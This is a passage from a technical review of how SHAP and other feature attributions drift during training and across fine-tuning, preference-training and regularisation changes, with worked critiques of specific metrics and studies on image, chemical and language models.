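where $P$ is the probe set and $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation. Drift is 0 if the tokens keep their order and averages 1 if the two orders are unrelated. Dividing by the total has no effect on it, because ranks don't depend on scale.

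The Reasoning Stabilization Point (RSP) is the first epoch at which the average drift over a window of $w$ epochs is no higher than a threshold $\tau$:

$$\text{RSP}=\min\Bigl\{t:\frac1w\sum_{k=0}^{w-1}D_{t+k}\le\tau\Bigr\},\qquad\tau=\text{median}(D_2,\dots,D_T)$$

Dhayalkar used a window of two. The RSP was 3.0 for both models on both tasks, and in four further settings with a planted token. He concluded that explanations stabilise early, by the time accuracy levels off or before.

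But the definition produces this result for any steadily falling curve. Five epochs give four drift values, $D_2>D_3>D_4>D_5$, and their median is the average of the middle two, $(D_3+D_4)/2$. The window that starts at epoch 2 has an average of $(D_2+D_3)/2$, which is above the median because $D_2>D_4$. The window that starts at epoch 3 has an average of $(D_3+D_4)/2$, which is the median itself. The RSP is therefore always 3, as two invented curves show:

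| | $D_2$ | $D_3$ | $D_4$ | $D_5$ | Median | Average from epoch 2 | Average from epoch 3 | RSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settles quickly | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.045 | 0.275 | 0.045 | 3 |
| Hardly settles | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.485 | 0.495 | 0.485 | 3 |

If the first drift value is the largest, the RSP is 3, even if the curve doesn't fall steadily. The exception is when $D_3$ is the smallest value and $D_2+D_3\le D_4+D_5$, in which case the RSP is 2.

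Dhayalkar also describes the RSP in words, as the point after which drift "remains below a threshold" for the whole window, which is stricter than requiring a low average. Under this condition, the RSP would always be 4 for a steadily falling curve, because $D_3$ is above the median while $D_4$ and $D_5$ are below it.

Longer training doesn't solve the problem, because about half the drift values always fall below a median threshold, so the supposed stabilisation point moves with the length of the run. For a falling curve over an odd number of epochs $T$, the formula gives epoch $(T+1)/2$, such as epoch 11 of 21 or epoch 51 of 101.

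The RSP being the same in every run is therefore no evidence about when explanations stabilise, or that they do so before accuracy peaks. In the four settings without a planted token, accuracy at epoch 3 was 0.2 to 1.0 percentage points below its peak, which shows only that the models were nearly at their best halfway through training. The drift curves are more informative, and Dhayalkar reports that they dropped early and then stayed low. But the drop may partly reflect the training schedule, because many schedules reduce the learning rate over time, and smaller updates tend to produce less drift whatever the model has learned.

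### The planted-token test

In his second experiment, Dhayalkar gave the models a shortcut by adding a special token to the start of 80% of the training examples, with one token for each label. He left the validation data unchanged. On 200 of the altered training examples, he measured the share of the total attribution that went to the added token. This share peaked near epoch 3, although validation accuracy remained high.

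The result doesn't depend on the RSP, so the problem with the RSP's definition doesn't affect it. It shows that following a particular feature's attribution can reveal growing reliance on a cue that is missing from the validation data. The RSP didn't reveal the shortcut, since it was 3 with and without the planted token. The general drift curve was also poorly suited to finding the shortcut, because Dhayalkar calculated it on validation examples, which didn't contain the token. A probe set can only reveal a shortcut if the cue varies within the set or differs from the background data.

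Accuracy was not entirely blind to the shortcut either:

| Model and task | Peak accuracy, normal training | Peak accuracy, planted token |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, SST-2 | 91.2% | 89.9% |
| DistilBERT, QNLI | 88.9% | 84.6% |
| MiniLM, SST-2 | 92.1% | 90.6% |
| MiniLM, QNLI | 91.4% | 88.8% |

The planted token lowered performance by between 1.3 and 4.4 percentage points. The attributions are useful to a developer who has never trained the normal version and so can't measure this drop, but the developer would also have to know which token to watch. Dhayalkar knew because he had planted it, and he notes that real shortcuts may be subtler and harder to isolate.

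### A threshold based on noise

A better threshold would not depend on the other drift values in the run. For SHAP, re-explanation variation provides one. The analyst explains each checkpoint twice with independent samples, $a$ and $b$, and calculates the drift between the two explanations:

$$R_t=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x\in P}\Bigl[1-\rho\bigl(|\hat\phi^{a}_t(x)|,|\hat\phi^{b}_t(x)|\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The threshold can be the highest $R_t$ in the run. For a fair comparison, the drift between checkpoints should also come from separate samples.

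The attributions have settled by epoch $s$ if the drift between every pair of checkpoints from $s$ onwards is at most the threshold. Checking all pairs catches slow, steady change. There should be at least three checkpoints from $s$ onwards, because the last checkpoint alone would always pass.

Suppose the threshold is 0.06 for both curves in the RSP table. In the run that settles quickly, the drift from epoch 2 to epoch 3 is already 0.05, so its attributions settled by epoch 2 if the longer-range comparisons are also within the threshold. The other run's attributions haven't settled at all. We could not have reached that conclusion for a falling curve using the median threshold.

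This threshold depends on the number of SHAP samples. More samples lower $R_t$, so smaller changes become detectable and the settling point may come later. The analyst should also choose the smallest shift that would matter in practice before looking at the curve. For a method without random sampling, such as gradient×input, $R_t$ is zero, so that smallest shift has to be the threshold.

### Attributions that grow with confidence

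*Identifying Trends in Feature Attributions during Training of Neural Networks*, a 2023 workshop paper by Terzieva, Muschalik and colleagues, is an early study of how attributions change over time. The researchers trained image classifiers on FashionMNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles). During training, they explained seen and unseen images with layer-wise relevance propagation and Grad-CAM, and summarised each set of attributions by its total size and its entropy. Entropy is high when many pixels share the attribution and low when a few receive most of it.

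With relevance propagation, the attributions grew and their entropy fell on both datasets. The network fitted FashionMNIST well and slightly overfitted CIFAR-10, so the published paper suggests that the trend is independent of overfitting. Two datasets are weak evidence for this, especially since they differ in their images as well as in the degree of overfitting. The Grad-CAM values were too volatile to yield significant results.

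The attributions could be growing because the model is becoming more confident. A classifier can usually reduce its training loss by scaling up its logits, even after it classifies every training example correctly. For example, if a binary classifier's log-odds for the correct class double from 2 to 4, the loss falls from 0.127 to 0.018. Relevance propagation divides up the output score, so if the score doubles and nothing else changes, every attribution doubles too. The same is true of SHAP values for log-odds.

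Scaling every attribution equally wouldn't change the entropy of their shares. But the entropy would fall if the real effects grew while a layer of noise stayed the same. Suppose two features have real effects, four others have only noise, and training doubles the real effects:

| | Real effects | Noise | Total | Entropy of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 0.4 and 0.2 | 0.1 on each of four features | 1.0 | 2.32 bits |
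| Later | 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.1 on each of four features | 1.6 | 2.00 bits |

The attributions grow and become more concentrated, even though the model relies on the same two features in the same proportion. When the explained output is a probability, greater confidence can instead raise the entropy. In the earlier example where the log-odds doubled, the entropy of the probability shares rose from 0.92 to 0.97 bits. A plot of attribution size or entropy over time should therefore appear next to a plot of the model's average confidence.

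### Interactions behind the SHAP values

SHAP values can stay constant across epochs even when the model changes how it combines features. For example, training might turn the model $\frac12x_1+\frac12x_2$ into $x_1x_2$. For the input (1, 1) and a background of zeros, each feature's SHAP value is ½ at both checkpoints. But the earlier model adds a separate effect for each feature, while the later one outputs zero unless both features are nonzero.

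Interactions make this difference visible. The interaction $I(S)$ is the part of the output that appears only when all the features in $S$ are present, after subtracting the effects of smaller sets:

$$I(S)=v(S)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{\varnothing\ne L\subsetneq S}I(L)$$

Chen, Lou and colleagues (2023), in *HarsanyiNet*, built a neural network around an identity that John Harsanyi proved in 1963:

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\ni j}\frac{I(S)}{|S|}$$

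A feature's Shapley value is the sum of all the interactions that include it, each divided by the number of features in that interaction. This is because, when features are added in random order, $I(S)$ appears when the last member of $S$ is added, and every member is equally likely to be last. In the example, the earlier model has two single-feature effects of ½, and the later model has one interaction of 1, which the two features split equally.

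In *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024), Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University studied how interactions change during training. They trained networks for 512 epochs to classify images, text and 3D shapes. To limit the number of subsets, they randomly chose ten image patches, words or clusters of points from each input. The output they explained was the log-odds of the correct class.

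They grouped the interactions by order, the number of features involved, and found the same sequence in all the networks:

1. Before training, most of the interaction strength was in the middle orders. Random noise would produce this pattern, because ten features form 252 sets of five but only ten sets of one.
2. In the first phase, the middle and high orders faded and the low orders grew.
3. In the second phase, the networks learned interactions of gradually increasing order.

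Zhang, Lin and colleagues connect the second phase with overfitting. Interactions from training images resembled those from test images less as their order increased. When the researchers gave a few training examples wrong labels, the networks used interactions of much higher order to classify those examples than to classify the rest. They also report that the second phase starts when the gap between training and test loss begins to grow, but this is partly circular because they used that growth to mark the start of the phase. Their observation that most of the networks had mainly the lowest-order interactions just before that point is less circular.

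A later report by the group, *Technical Report* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), divides training into three phases. It counts an interaction as generalisable if a second network, trained on the test data, also had it, with the same sign. The interactions that networks learned late in training were mostly complex and seldom generalisable.

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, derived the second phase mathematically. They treat learning as a regression in which noise disturbs each interaction, and the variance of the noise, $2^k\sigma^2$, doubles with each increase in the order $k$. For one interaction on its own, their model reduces to

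$$\text{learned strength}=\frac{\text{final strength}}{1+4^k\sigma^2}$$

With noise of $\sigma^2=0.1$, a single-feature effect reaches 71% of its final strength and a three-feature interaction only 14%. With $\sigma^2=0.001$, they reach 99.6% and 94%. So if the noise fades during training, complex interactions emerge later. But Ren and colleagues assume that the noise fades, and they choose $\sigma^2$ at each epoch to fit the data. The good match with real networks therefore supports the predicted mix of orders, but not a prediction of when each order will appear. Because outputs grow during training, they also divide the strengths by their average at each epoch, so larger outputs alone can't explain the change in the mix.

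Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) later applied the same approach to large language models in *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, tracking interactions between words while fine-tuning models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Within roughly the first 1,000 steps, fine-tuning removed many complex interactions, about half of them positive and half negative. Afterwards, the models mostly gained new interactions of the same kind, which rarely appeared in other language models. Because positive and negative interactions can cancel when summed for a feature, many of these changes might barely affect its SHAP value.

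Their way of counting may exaggerate the late gains. An interaction counts as preserved only if it has been present at every checkpoint so far, and any other interaction that is present counts as newly emerged. One that disappears at a single checkpoint and then returns is counted as new from then on. The preserved group can only shrink, and with more frequent checkpoints there are more chances for interactions to drop out of it.

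An analyst with about ten features can add interactions to a SHAP curve with little extra computation. If KernelSHAP evaluates all 1,024 subsets, the same values of $v(S)$ are enough to calculate every interaction. High-order estimates are noisier, though, because each combines more values of $v(S)$. If every $v(S)$ has an independent error of 0.01, the standard error is 0.02 for a two-feature interaction and 0.32 for a ten-feature interaction. Using the same background rows for all subsets and checkpoints makes the errors partly cancel, as it does for SHAP values.

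## Attributions before and after a change of training stage

A new training stage changes the data, the objective or the set of trainable parameters, and sometimes all three. Few studies of such changes include the paired control run described earlier, so most can't show whether the new objective or data caused the attributions to shift. Only two of the main studies below used SHAP.

### New classes of image

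The most direct SHAP evidence comes from continual learning, in which a network learns a series of tasks and loses access to most or all of the earlier data. In *Is Our Continual Learner Reliable?*, Cai, Ling and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers with nine continual-learning methods on three datasets. They split CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes, CIFAR-100 into ten tasks of ten classes, and Tiny ImageNet into ten tasks of twenty classes. They used expected gradients to compute attributions for test images from each task just after the network had learned it, and again for the same images after every later task.

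To compare two explanations of an image, they scale the SHAP values so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, and mark the top 30% of pixels as important. Let $s_\tau(i)$ be the scaled value of pixel $i$ after the image's own task $\tau$, and $s_t(i)$ its value after a later task $t$. If $P_\tau$ and $P_t$ are the two sets of important pixels, the SHAP consistency is

$$\text{SHAPC}_{\tau,t}=\frac{\sum_{i\in P_\tau\cap P_t}e^{-|s_t(i)-s_\tau(i)|}}{\sum_{i\in P_\tau\cup P_t}e^{-|s_t(i)-s_\tau(i)|}}$$

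This score is the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in either, with less weight on pixels whose values changed a lot. Even with these weights, if the two regions are identical, the numerator and denominator are equal, so the score is 1 however much the values inside the region have changed.

Averaged over images and tasks and multiplied by 100, the scores on CIFAR-10 were:

| Method | Consistency | Final accuracy (%) | Forgetting (points) |
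|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | 45.29 | 63.24 | 26.71 |
| X-DER | 34.37 | 67.02 | 15.93 |
| Co2L | 33.63 | 73.93 | 25.13 |
| BFP | 31.88 | 77.14 | 12.66 |
| DER | 31.26 | 71.54 | 27.93 |
| DER++ | 31.18 | 73.36 | 23.42 |
| A-GEM | 26.92 | 20.64 | 94.16 |
| LwF | 25.08 | 19.61 | 96.16 |
| SI | 23.03 | 19.45 | 93.03 |

Forgetting is the average drop from a task's best accuracy to its final accuracy. LwF and SI penalize changes to what the network has learned, while the other seven methods reuse up to 500 stored images from earlier tasks.

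Even unrelated attributions would overlap somewhat by chance. Two random regions that each cover 30% of an image share 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 of it and together cover 0.51, so their overlap is 0.09/0.51, or about 0.18. The weights raise this somewhat, because pixels in only one region tend to have changed more. If the scaled values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance score would be 0.24. The bottom three methods therefore score close to what unrelated attributions would. Real attributions from unrelated networks might overlap even more than random regions, since objects are often in the middle of the picture.

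Forgetting could also explain low consistency. A network that classifies the newest of five tasks correctly and everything else incorrectly has an accuracy of about 20%. A-GEM, LwF and SI had forgotten the old classes almost completely, so it isn't surprising that the attributions for old images changed. Across the nine methods, Spearman's correlation between forgetting and consistency is −0.65 on CIFAR-10, −0.83 on CIFAR-100 and −0.98 on Tiny ImageNet. On Tiny ImageNet, the methods rank almost the same by SHAP consistency as by how little they forget.

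Forgetting can't explain the gap in consistency between iCaRL and BFP on CIFAR-10, though. BFP forgot less than half as much and was 14 points more accurate, but its consistency was 13 points lower. Cai and colleagues suggest that iCaRL holds the network's internal representation in place by storing typical images of each class and penalising departures from the previous network. BFP lets the representation move as long as a linear transformation can undo the change. They also point out that, because iCaRL is so stable, a network that learns a task poorly continues to classify it poorly. They recommend choosing the more consistent of two equally accurate methods, but this makes sense only if the original attributions were worth preserving.

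The highest achievable score is also unclear. Expected gradients samples at random, so even an unchanged network would score below 100, and the study didn't measure by how much. If two explanations of the same checkpoint had 80% of their important pixels in common, the score would be about 67. If the weights are ignored, iCaRL's score of 45 corresponds to 62% of the pixels in common, and BFP's score of 32 corresponds to 48%. On CIFAR-100, the two methods had nearly equal accuracy and forgetting and differed in consistency by only 3.5 points. Without repeated explanations or training runs, we can't tell whether a gap that small is real.

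The paper doesn't specify which class it explained or which background images it used. If it explained the predicted class, the explained output would have changed whenever the network forgot an image's label, which would strengthen the link with forgetting.

The threshold affects the size of the scores more than the ranking of the methods. On CIFAR-100, LwF scored 19, 28 and 42 at thresholds of 10%, 30% and 50%, while the unweighted chance level was 5, 18 and 33. LwF's margin over chance therefore shrank as its score grew. Cai and colleagues chose 30% because they thought it separated the methods best, but their results show larger gaps between methods at 10%.

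### Unfreezing a network trained on chest X-rays

Attributions can also change when the objective and data stay the same but more of the network starts to train. In *When Fine-Tuning Changes the Evidence*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) compared three image networks before and after such a change. The highlighted area stayed in roughly the same place, but its exact shape changed by an amount that depended on the network. Their position paper, *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (2026), gives the full design of what appears to be the same experiment.

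The networks, DenseNet201, ResNet50V2 and InceptionV3, were pretrained on ordinary photographs and then learned to sort X-rays into five classes. Only the final layer trained for the first ten epochs. All layers except the normalisation layers trained for the next ten, at a tenth of the learning rate. Elangovan and Ting compared the attributions at epoch 8 with those at epoch 19, using the 2,430 test images that all three networks classified correctly both times. Using only these images removes cases where the attributions changed because the model corrected a mistake, but it also excludes the difficult images.

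They didn't use SHAP. Their two methods, LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, both combine the activations of a late layer with gradients to produce a heatmap. LayerCAM weights each position separately, while Grad-CAM++ calculates one weight for each whole feature map. They scaled every heatmap from 0 to 1, kept the area above 0.2, and measured the overlap between the two epochs as the intersection divided by the union. The average overlap was:

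| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 was the most stable network when measured with LayerCAM, but DenseNet201 was the most stable with Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting conclude that stability depends on the combination of network and attribution method, and that researchers should report results from at least two methods.

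The reversal looks weaker in the results for each class. The averages give rarer classes more weight, so tuberculosis accounts for 53% of the total although it makes up 4% of the test set.

| Class | Weight | LayerCAM: DenseNet201 | LayerCAM: InceptionV3 | Grad-CAM++: DenseNet201 | Grad-CAM++: InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.235 | 0.833 | 0.806 | 0.816 | 0.622 |
| Pneumonia | 0.087 | 0.711 | 0.774 | 0.677 | 0.606 |
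| Tuberculosis | 0.528 | 0.617 | 0.775 | 0.615 | 0.688 |
| COVID-19 | 0.089 | 0.825 | 0.720 | 0.818 | 0.404 |
| Lung opacity | 0.062 | 0.695 | 0.767 | 0.691 | 0.725 |

The order of the two networks reverses only for pneumonia. In each of the other four classes, the same network leads with both methods, and the average reverses because the sizes of the leads change. InceptionV3's entire lead under LayerCAM comes from tuberculosis, and it shrinks from 0.078 to 0.019 when every image is weighted equally. ResNet50V2's heatmaps changed the most in every class with both methods.

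The choice of measure matters as much as the choice of method. With LayerCAM, InceptionV3 had the highest overlap between epochs but the lowest pixel-by-pixel correlation, at 0.22, while ResNet50V2 had the lowest overlap and the highest correlation, at 0.40. This may be because overlap depends on the size of the highlighted area. Two unrelated heatmaps that each cover 87% of an image would overlap by about 0.77.

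The claim that coarse location stayed stable is based on the heatmap's centre of mass, which moved by 9% to 14% of the image diagonal, or 29 to 44 pixels in images 224 pixels wide. The centre of mass can also miss changes, because it doesn't move if a heatmap spreads out evenly in all directions.

Each network appears to have been trained only once, so the differences between them could be partly due to the random seed. There was also no run that kept the early layers frozen until epoch 19. Such a run would have shown how much the heatmaps change with extra training alone.

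Fine-tuning all the layers doesn't necessarily change what a network relies on. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) examined one attention head in a chest X-ray model that responded to text annotations in the corner of the image. The head did so on 123 of 200 images before full fine-tuning, and on 121 of those 123 afterwards. The annotations were correlated with disease in the training data, so training did not discourage their use. The result is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if the new data contradicted that correlation.

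An update can harm a model even when its heatmaps stay stable. *Explanation Stability of Test-Time Adaptation in Computational Pathology* (2026) studied models that adapt during use to tissue images from new hospitals. Methods that left most of the network frozen kept the heatmaps stable, but several methods that preserved the heatmaps made the models' confidence less reliable.

### Fine-tuning a chemical language model

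The clearest SHAP evidence of stability comes from chemistry. In *What can attribution methods show us about chemical language models?*, Hödl, Kachman and colleagues (2024) used MegaMolBART, a model pretrained on about 1.45 billion molecules written as strings of characters. They trained it on 11,804 measurements to predict solubility in water. In some versions they trained only a new output module, and in others they updated the pretrained encoder as well.

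This design is close to the paired control, because both branches start from the same pretrained model and train on the same measurements. The original pretrained model doesn't predict solubility, so it has no matching output to explain, which is a common problem with changes of stage. Adding an output module to the frozen encoder creates that output.

Fine-tuning the encoder made the predictions much more accurate. On 578 molecules with reliable measurements, the mean absolute error in log-solubility fell from 0.84 to 0.44 with a linear output layer, and from 0.67 to 0.45 with a deeper one. But Hödl and colleagues report that the attributions were highly similar for all the versions they explained with SHAP, whether or not the encoder was fine-tuned.

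Fine-tuning may have refined the predictions without changing which atoms mattered. SHAP gave oxygen and nitrogen atoms positive contributions and carbon skeletons negative ones, which makes chemical sense. *Probing Chemical Language Models* (2026) offers some indirect support. It tested how well simple classifiers could detect parts of a molecule from a model's internal representations, and found that fine-tuning changed the results noticeably less than pretraining did.

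But SHAP itself may have produced much of the similarity. It needs to leave out tokens to calculate attributions, and a molecule's string often becomes invalid when one is missing. Hödl and colleagues compare this to hiding random letters of a word. If the model's output for an invalid string depends mainly on which token is missing, the attributions will look alike whatever the model has learned about solubility.

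*Using test-time augmentation to investigate explainable AI* (Hartog, Krüger and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence for this explanation. Hartog and colleagues applied eight attribution methods, including SHAP, to models that predict whether a molecule causes mutations. Some models had a pretrained encoder, some had a random encoder with a trained output module, and some had no training. The same molecule can be written as several strings, and the attributions varied between these strings by similar amounts in all three kinds of model. The share of the attribution that went to substructures known to cause mutations was also about the same. Hartog and colleagues suspect that the attributions mostly reflect how the text is split into tokens.

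They compared summary statistics, however, and two models can give the same share to a group of atoms but differ on individual molecules. SHAP and integrated gradients were also partial exceptions, because their attributions varied more in the randomised models. A stronger test of Hödl and colleagues' result would compare the fine-tuned model's SHAP values with those of an untrained copy, molecule by molecule. If these were nearly as similar as the values Hödl and colleagues compared, the stability they found would be weak evidence about fine-tuning.

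High cosine similarity also leaves room for a large shift. Among the five most accurate MegaMolBART versions, one of them with a frozen encoder, the average similarity between any two was at least 0.77. This comparison mixes SHAP with a second method, which combines attention weights and gradients. For two attribution vectors of equal length, the length of the shift relative to either vector is $\sqrt{2-2c}$, where $c$ is their cosine similarity:

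| Cosine similarity | Length of the shift |
|---|---|
| 0.77 | 68% |
| 0.90 | 45% |
| 0.95 | 32% |
| 0.99 | 14% |

With the second method, the attributions differed much more between frozen and fine-tuned encoders. This could mean that SHAP missed a real change, but the second method also required an extra token that the pretrained encoder had never learned to use. That made the frozen versions poor predictors, which may be why their attributions differed.

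### Olmo-3 from supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning

Tan and colleagues' study of Olmo-3-7B-Think covers three consecutive stages of training. The model first went through supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and then reinforcement learning, with rewards for answers that a program can check. The study used one checkpoint from after DPO and three from the reinforcement-learning stage.

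The prompts came from IFEval, a test of whether a model follows instructions such as avoiding commas. As noted earlier, Tan and colleagues used relevance propagation to explain the gap between the first wrong token and a better one:

$$\Delta\ell=\ell(\text{wrong token})-\ell(\text{better token})$$

where $\ell$ is a token's logit. Positive relevance means that a piece of text favours the wrong token, and negative relevance means that it favours the better one. They used the same prompts and pairs of tokens for every checkpoint, and added up the relevance of three parts of the text: the instruction, the rest of the request (the query), and the answer so far.

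The two large changes during supervised fine-tuning came mainly from the query and the answer so far, which favoured the wrong token less and less. The instruction's relevance fell more steadily. DPO then made the relevance of all three parts more negative, and reinforcement learning had a smaller effect. Tan and colleagues suggest that IFEval tests skills that supervised fine-tuning targets more directly, and that the earlier stages had left fewer mistakes to correct.

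The selection effect described earlier is probably strong here, because the selection procedure also required the model to prefer the wrong token by a logit difference of more than 1. The comparison between the last supervised checkpoint and the DPO checkpoint is safer, since neither was used to select cases. But the sample still contains no prompts that the model got right at step 1,000 and wrong later, so it can show how training corrected old mistakes but not whether it introduced new ones.

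A more basic limit comes from the explained output. Relevance propagation divides up $\Delta\ell$, so the relevances roughly add up to it:

$$R_{\text{instruction}}+R_{\text{query}}+R_{\text{answer}}\approx\Delta\ell$$

When the model learns to prefer the better token, $\Delta\ell$ falls, and the total relevance must fall with it. The negative shift in the total is therefore largely a restatement of the improvement, and the new information is in how the shift divides among the three parts.

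The sum is only approximate, partly because this version of relevance propagation doesn't strictly preserve the total. Tan and colleagues also exclude special tokens and divide each case's relevances by the largest remaining one, which can distort the division among the parts. Here is an invented case in which each part is a single token:

| | Instruction | Query | Answer so far |
|---|---|---|---|
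| Earlier, original | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| Later, original | −1 | +1 | −0.5 |
| Earlier, divided by 2 | −0.5 | +1 | +1 |
| Later, divided by 1 | −1 | +1 | −0.5 |

Before the division, the instruction's relevance stays the same and the query's is halved. After it, the instruction's relevance seems to double and the query's seems unchanged. The division could similarly explain part of the steady fall in the instruction's relevance, so it would help to see the undivided values too.

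The sizes of the shifts also can't be used to rank the stages by influence, because the stages differ in length, data and order, and no run continued supervised fine-tuning in place of DPO.

### The lack of SHAP studies of language models

Published SHAP comparisons of a base language model with its fine-tuned and preference-trained versions are very hard to find. The direct SHAP evidence on changes of training stage comes almost entirely from Cai and colleagues' study of image classifiers and Hödl and colleagues' study of a chemical model. Neither study involved preference training or measured how much attributions vary when the same model is explained again.

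Researchers who compare stages of language models tend to use tools other than SHAP. In their work on fine-tuning, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues tracked interactions between words. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, compared base and chat models using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activations down into more interpretable features. Some features in the base models came to respond to harmful instructions in the chat models, and intervening on those features confirmed that they play a part in refusals. These features are internal to the model, so the result doesn't show how much each word of a prompt contributed to a refusal.

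The amount of computation SHAP requires is one likely reason for the lack of SHAP studies. Tan and colleagues' IFEval prompts averaged 54 tokens, and their prompts from GAIA2, a test of AI agents, averaged over 12,000. At ten model evaluations per token, KernelSHAP would need 540 evaluations for a typical IFEval prompt and more than 120,000 for a GAIA2 prompt, at every checkpoint. Relevance propagation scores all the tokens in a prompt with one forward and one backward pass.

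Grouping the tokens makes SHAP practical to compute. If the instruction, the query and the answer so far are the three players, there are $2^3=8$ subsets, so eight evaluations per prompt and checkpoint give exact Shapley values for a fixed replacement text. Deleting the instruction usually leaves a natural request, but the other two parts need neutral replacements, which should be the same for every checkpoint. The three values would add up exactly to $\Delta\ell$ for the full text minus $\Delta\ell$ for the neutral text. A fall in their total would still partly measure the same improvement, but how the total is divided among the parts would no longer depend on the rules of relevance propagation.

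## How regularisation and training settings move attributions

A new training stage usually uses new settings, such as a lower learning rate or a stronger penalty on large weights. These settings can also change the attributions, sometimes without changing any predictions.

### L1 and L2 penalties on duplicated features

Take the duplicated salary column again. Every model $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ whose weights add up to 1 makes the same predictions, but a penalty on the weights can favour some of these models over others. An L2 penalty adds up the squared weights, and an L1 penalty adds up their absolute values:

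| Weights | L2 penalty | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.58 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 and −2 | 13 | 5 |

For an applicant with a value of 1 in both columns and a background of zeros, the SHAP values equal the weights, so the L2 penalty gives each column an attribution of ½. The L1 penalty rules out negative weights but is the same for every non-negative split of the total, so the split depends on the solver.

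Many L1 solvers update one weight at a time and keep only one of two identical columns. Suppose the loss is $\frac12(1-w_1-w_2)^2$, the penalty is $\lambda(|w_1|+|w_2|)$ and both weights start at zero. The solver first sets $w_1=1-\lambda$. Raising $w_2$ would then add at least as much penalty as it saves in loss, so $w_2$ stays at zero and the first column gets all the attribution only because the solver updated it first. If the lender switches from an L2 to an L1 penalty, the attributions can go from ½ and ½ to nearly 1 and 0 with almost no change in the predictions.

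An L2 penalty can also keep moving attributions after the predictions have settled. Without a penalty, gradient descent never changes $w_1-w_2$. With the penalty $\lambda(w_1^2+w_2^2)$ and learning rate $\eta$, each step multiplies this difference by $1-2\eta\lambda$. If $\eta=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.01$, the difference halves about every 350 steps. The two runs that would otherwise end at (0.7, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.8) slowly approach an equal split, so the attributions shift steadily between checkpoints without affecting the prediction for any real applicant.

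The effects of both penalties depend on the units of the features. If the second column records the same salary in units half as large, its values are twice as big and it needs half the weight for the same effect on the prediction. It then gets 80% of the credit under the L2 penalty and all of it under the L1 penalty. A change of scaling between stages can therefore look like a change in what the model learned.

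Elastic net combines the L1 and L2 penalties. In *TangledFeatures* (2025), a study of feature selection for predicting torsional angles, elastic net's top-k SHAP features overlapped much less across bootstrap samples when the predictors were correlated. The training rows also varied between samples, so the penalty was not the only cause of the lower overlap.

### Weight decay when the data change

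Neural networks are usually trained with an L2 penalty in the form of weight decay. Meyer and colleagues studied how weight decay affects explanations when a developer updates a model on slightly different data.

The first step limits how far the parameters $\theta$ can move. Let $d$ be the distance between the old and new datasets, found by pairing up their rows so that the total distance between partners is as small as possible. Let $L$ be the first model's sensitivity to its inputs, and let $\gamma\|\theta\|^2$ be the penalty. Changing the data raises the first model's loss by at most about $Ld$. The penalty makes the loss curve upwards, so a model at distance $\|\theta_2-\theta_1\|$ from the new minimum has an excess loss of at least $\gamma\|\theta_2-\theta_1\|^2$. Apart from a small constant, this gives

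$$\|\theta_2-\theta_1\|\le\sqrt{\frac{L\,d}{\gamma}}$$

The second step relates the change in parameters to the change in explanations, which in the theory are the gradients of the output with respect to the inputs. The average change in these gradients is at most $K\|\theta_2-\theta_1\|$, where $K$ measures how sensitive the gradients are to the parameters. For a network with one hidden layer, $K$ is smaller when the weights are smaller and the activation function is less curved. Weight decay should therefore help in two ways, by keeping the parameters closer together and by reducing $K$.

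The proof assumes that the loss is locally quadratic and that training finds a unique minimum. The limit on $K$ also assumes a smooth activation function and independent, normally distributed inputs. Real networks rarely meet all these conditions, and Meyer and colleagues use the bounds only to predict the direction of an effect. The bounds also don't cover everything that often changes between training stages, because the distance $d$ ignores labels and both models minimise the same kind of loss.

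In the experiments, networks with five layers of 50 nodes predicted whether a country's life expectancy was above the global median, using data from the World Health Organization (WHO). The first model learned from data before 2012 and the second from all years. Meyer and colleagues either fine-tuned the first model or retrained from the same random starting point:

| Weight decay | Parameter change, fine-tuned | Gradient change, fine-tuned | Parameter change, retrained | Gradient change, retrained |
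|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.69 | 0.201 | 3.97 | 0.295 |
| 0.001 | 1.53 | 0.122 | 3.50 | 0.150 |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.010 | 1.79 | 0.003 |

The strongest weight decay roughly halved the change in parameters, but it cut the change in gradients by a factor of 20 under fine-tuning and nearly 100 under retraining.

Much of that drop could be due to scale. Weight decay shrinks the weights, smaller weights produce smaller gradients, and small gradients can't differ by much. In a five-layer ReLU network without bias terms, halving every weight divides every gradient by 32. If two such networks are both scaled this way, the difference between their gradients also falls by a factor of 32, though the features' relative importance is unchanged. A classifier can keep its accuracy because halving the weights doesn't change which class scores highest.

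Scale is only part of the explanation. On loan applications from the HELOC dataset, stronger weight decay also made the two models agree more on their top five features and the signs of those features, and this agreement doesn't depend on scale. Dividing each gradient by its length before comparing models would separate the two effects more directly.

### Curvature, learning rate and training length

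Meyer and colleagues also replaced the ReLU activation, which has a sharp corner at zero, with softplus, a smooth version whose maximum curvature depends on a parameter $\beta$. On the WHO data with retraining, the average gradient change fell from 0.150 with ReLU to 0.102 with $\beta=10$ and 0.076 with $\beta=5$. The ranges across trials overlapped, and strong weight decay had a much larger effect.

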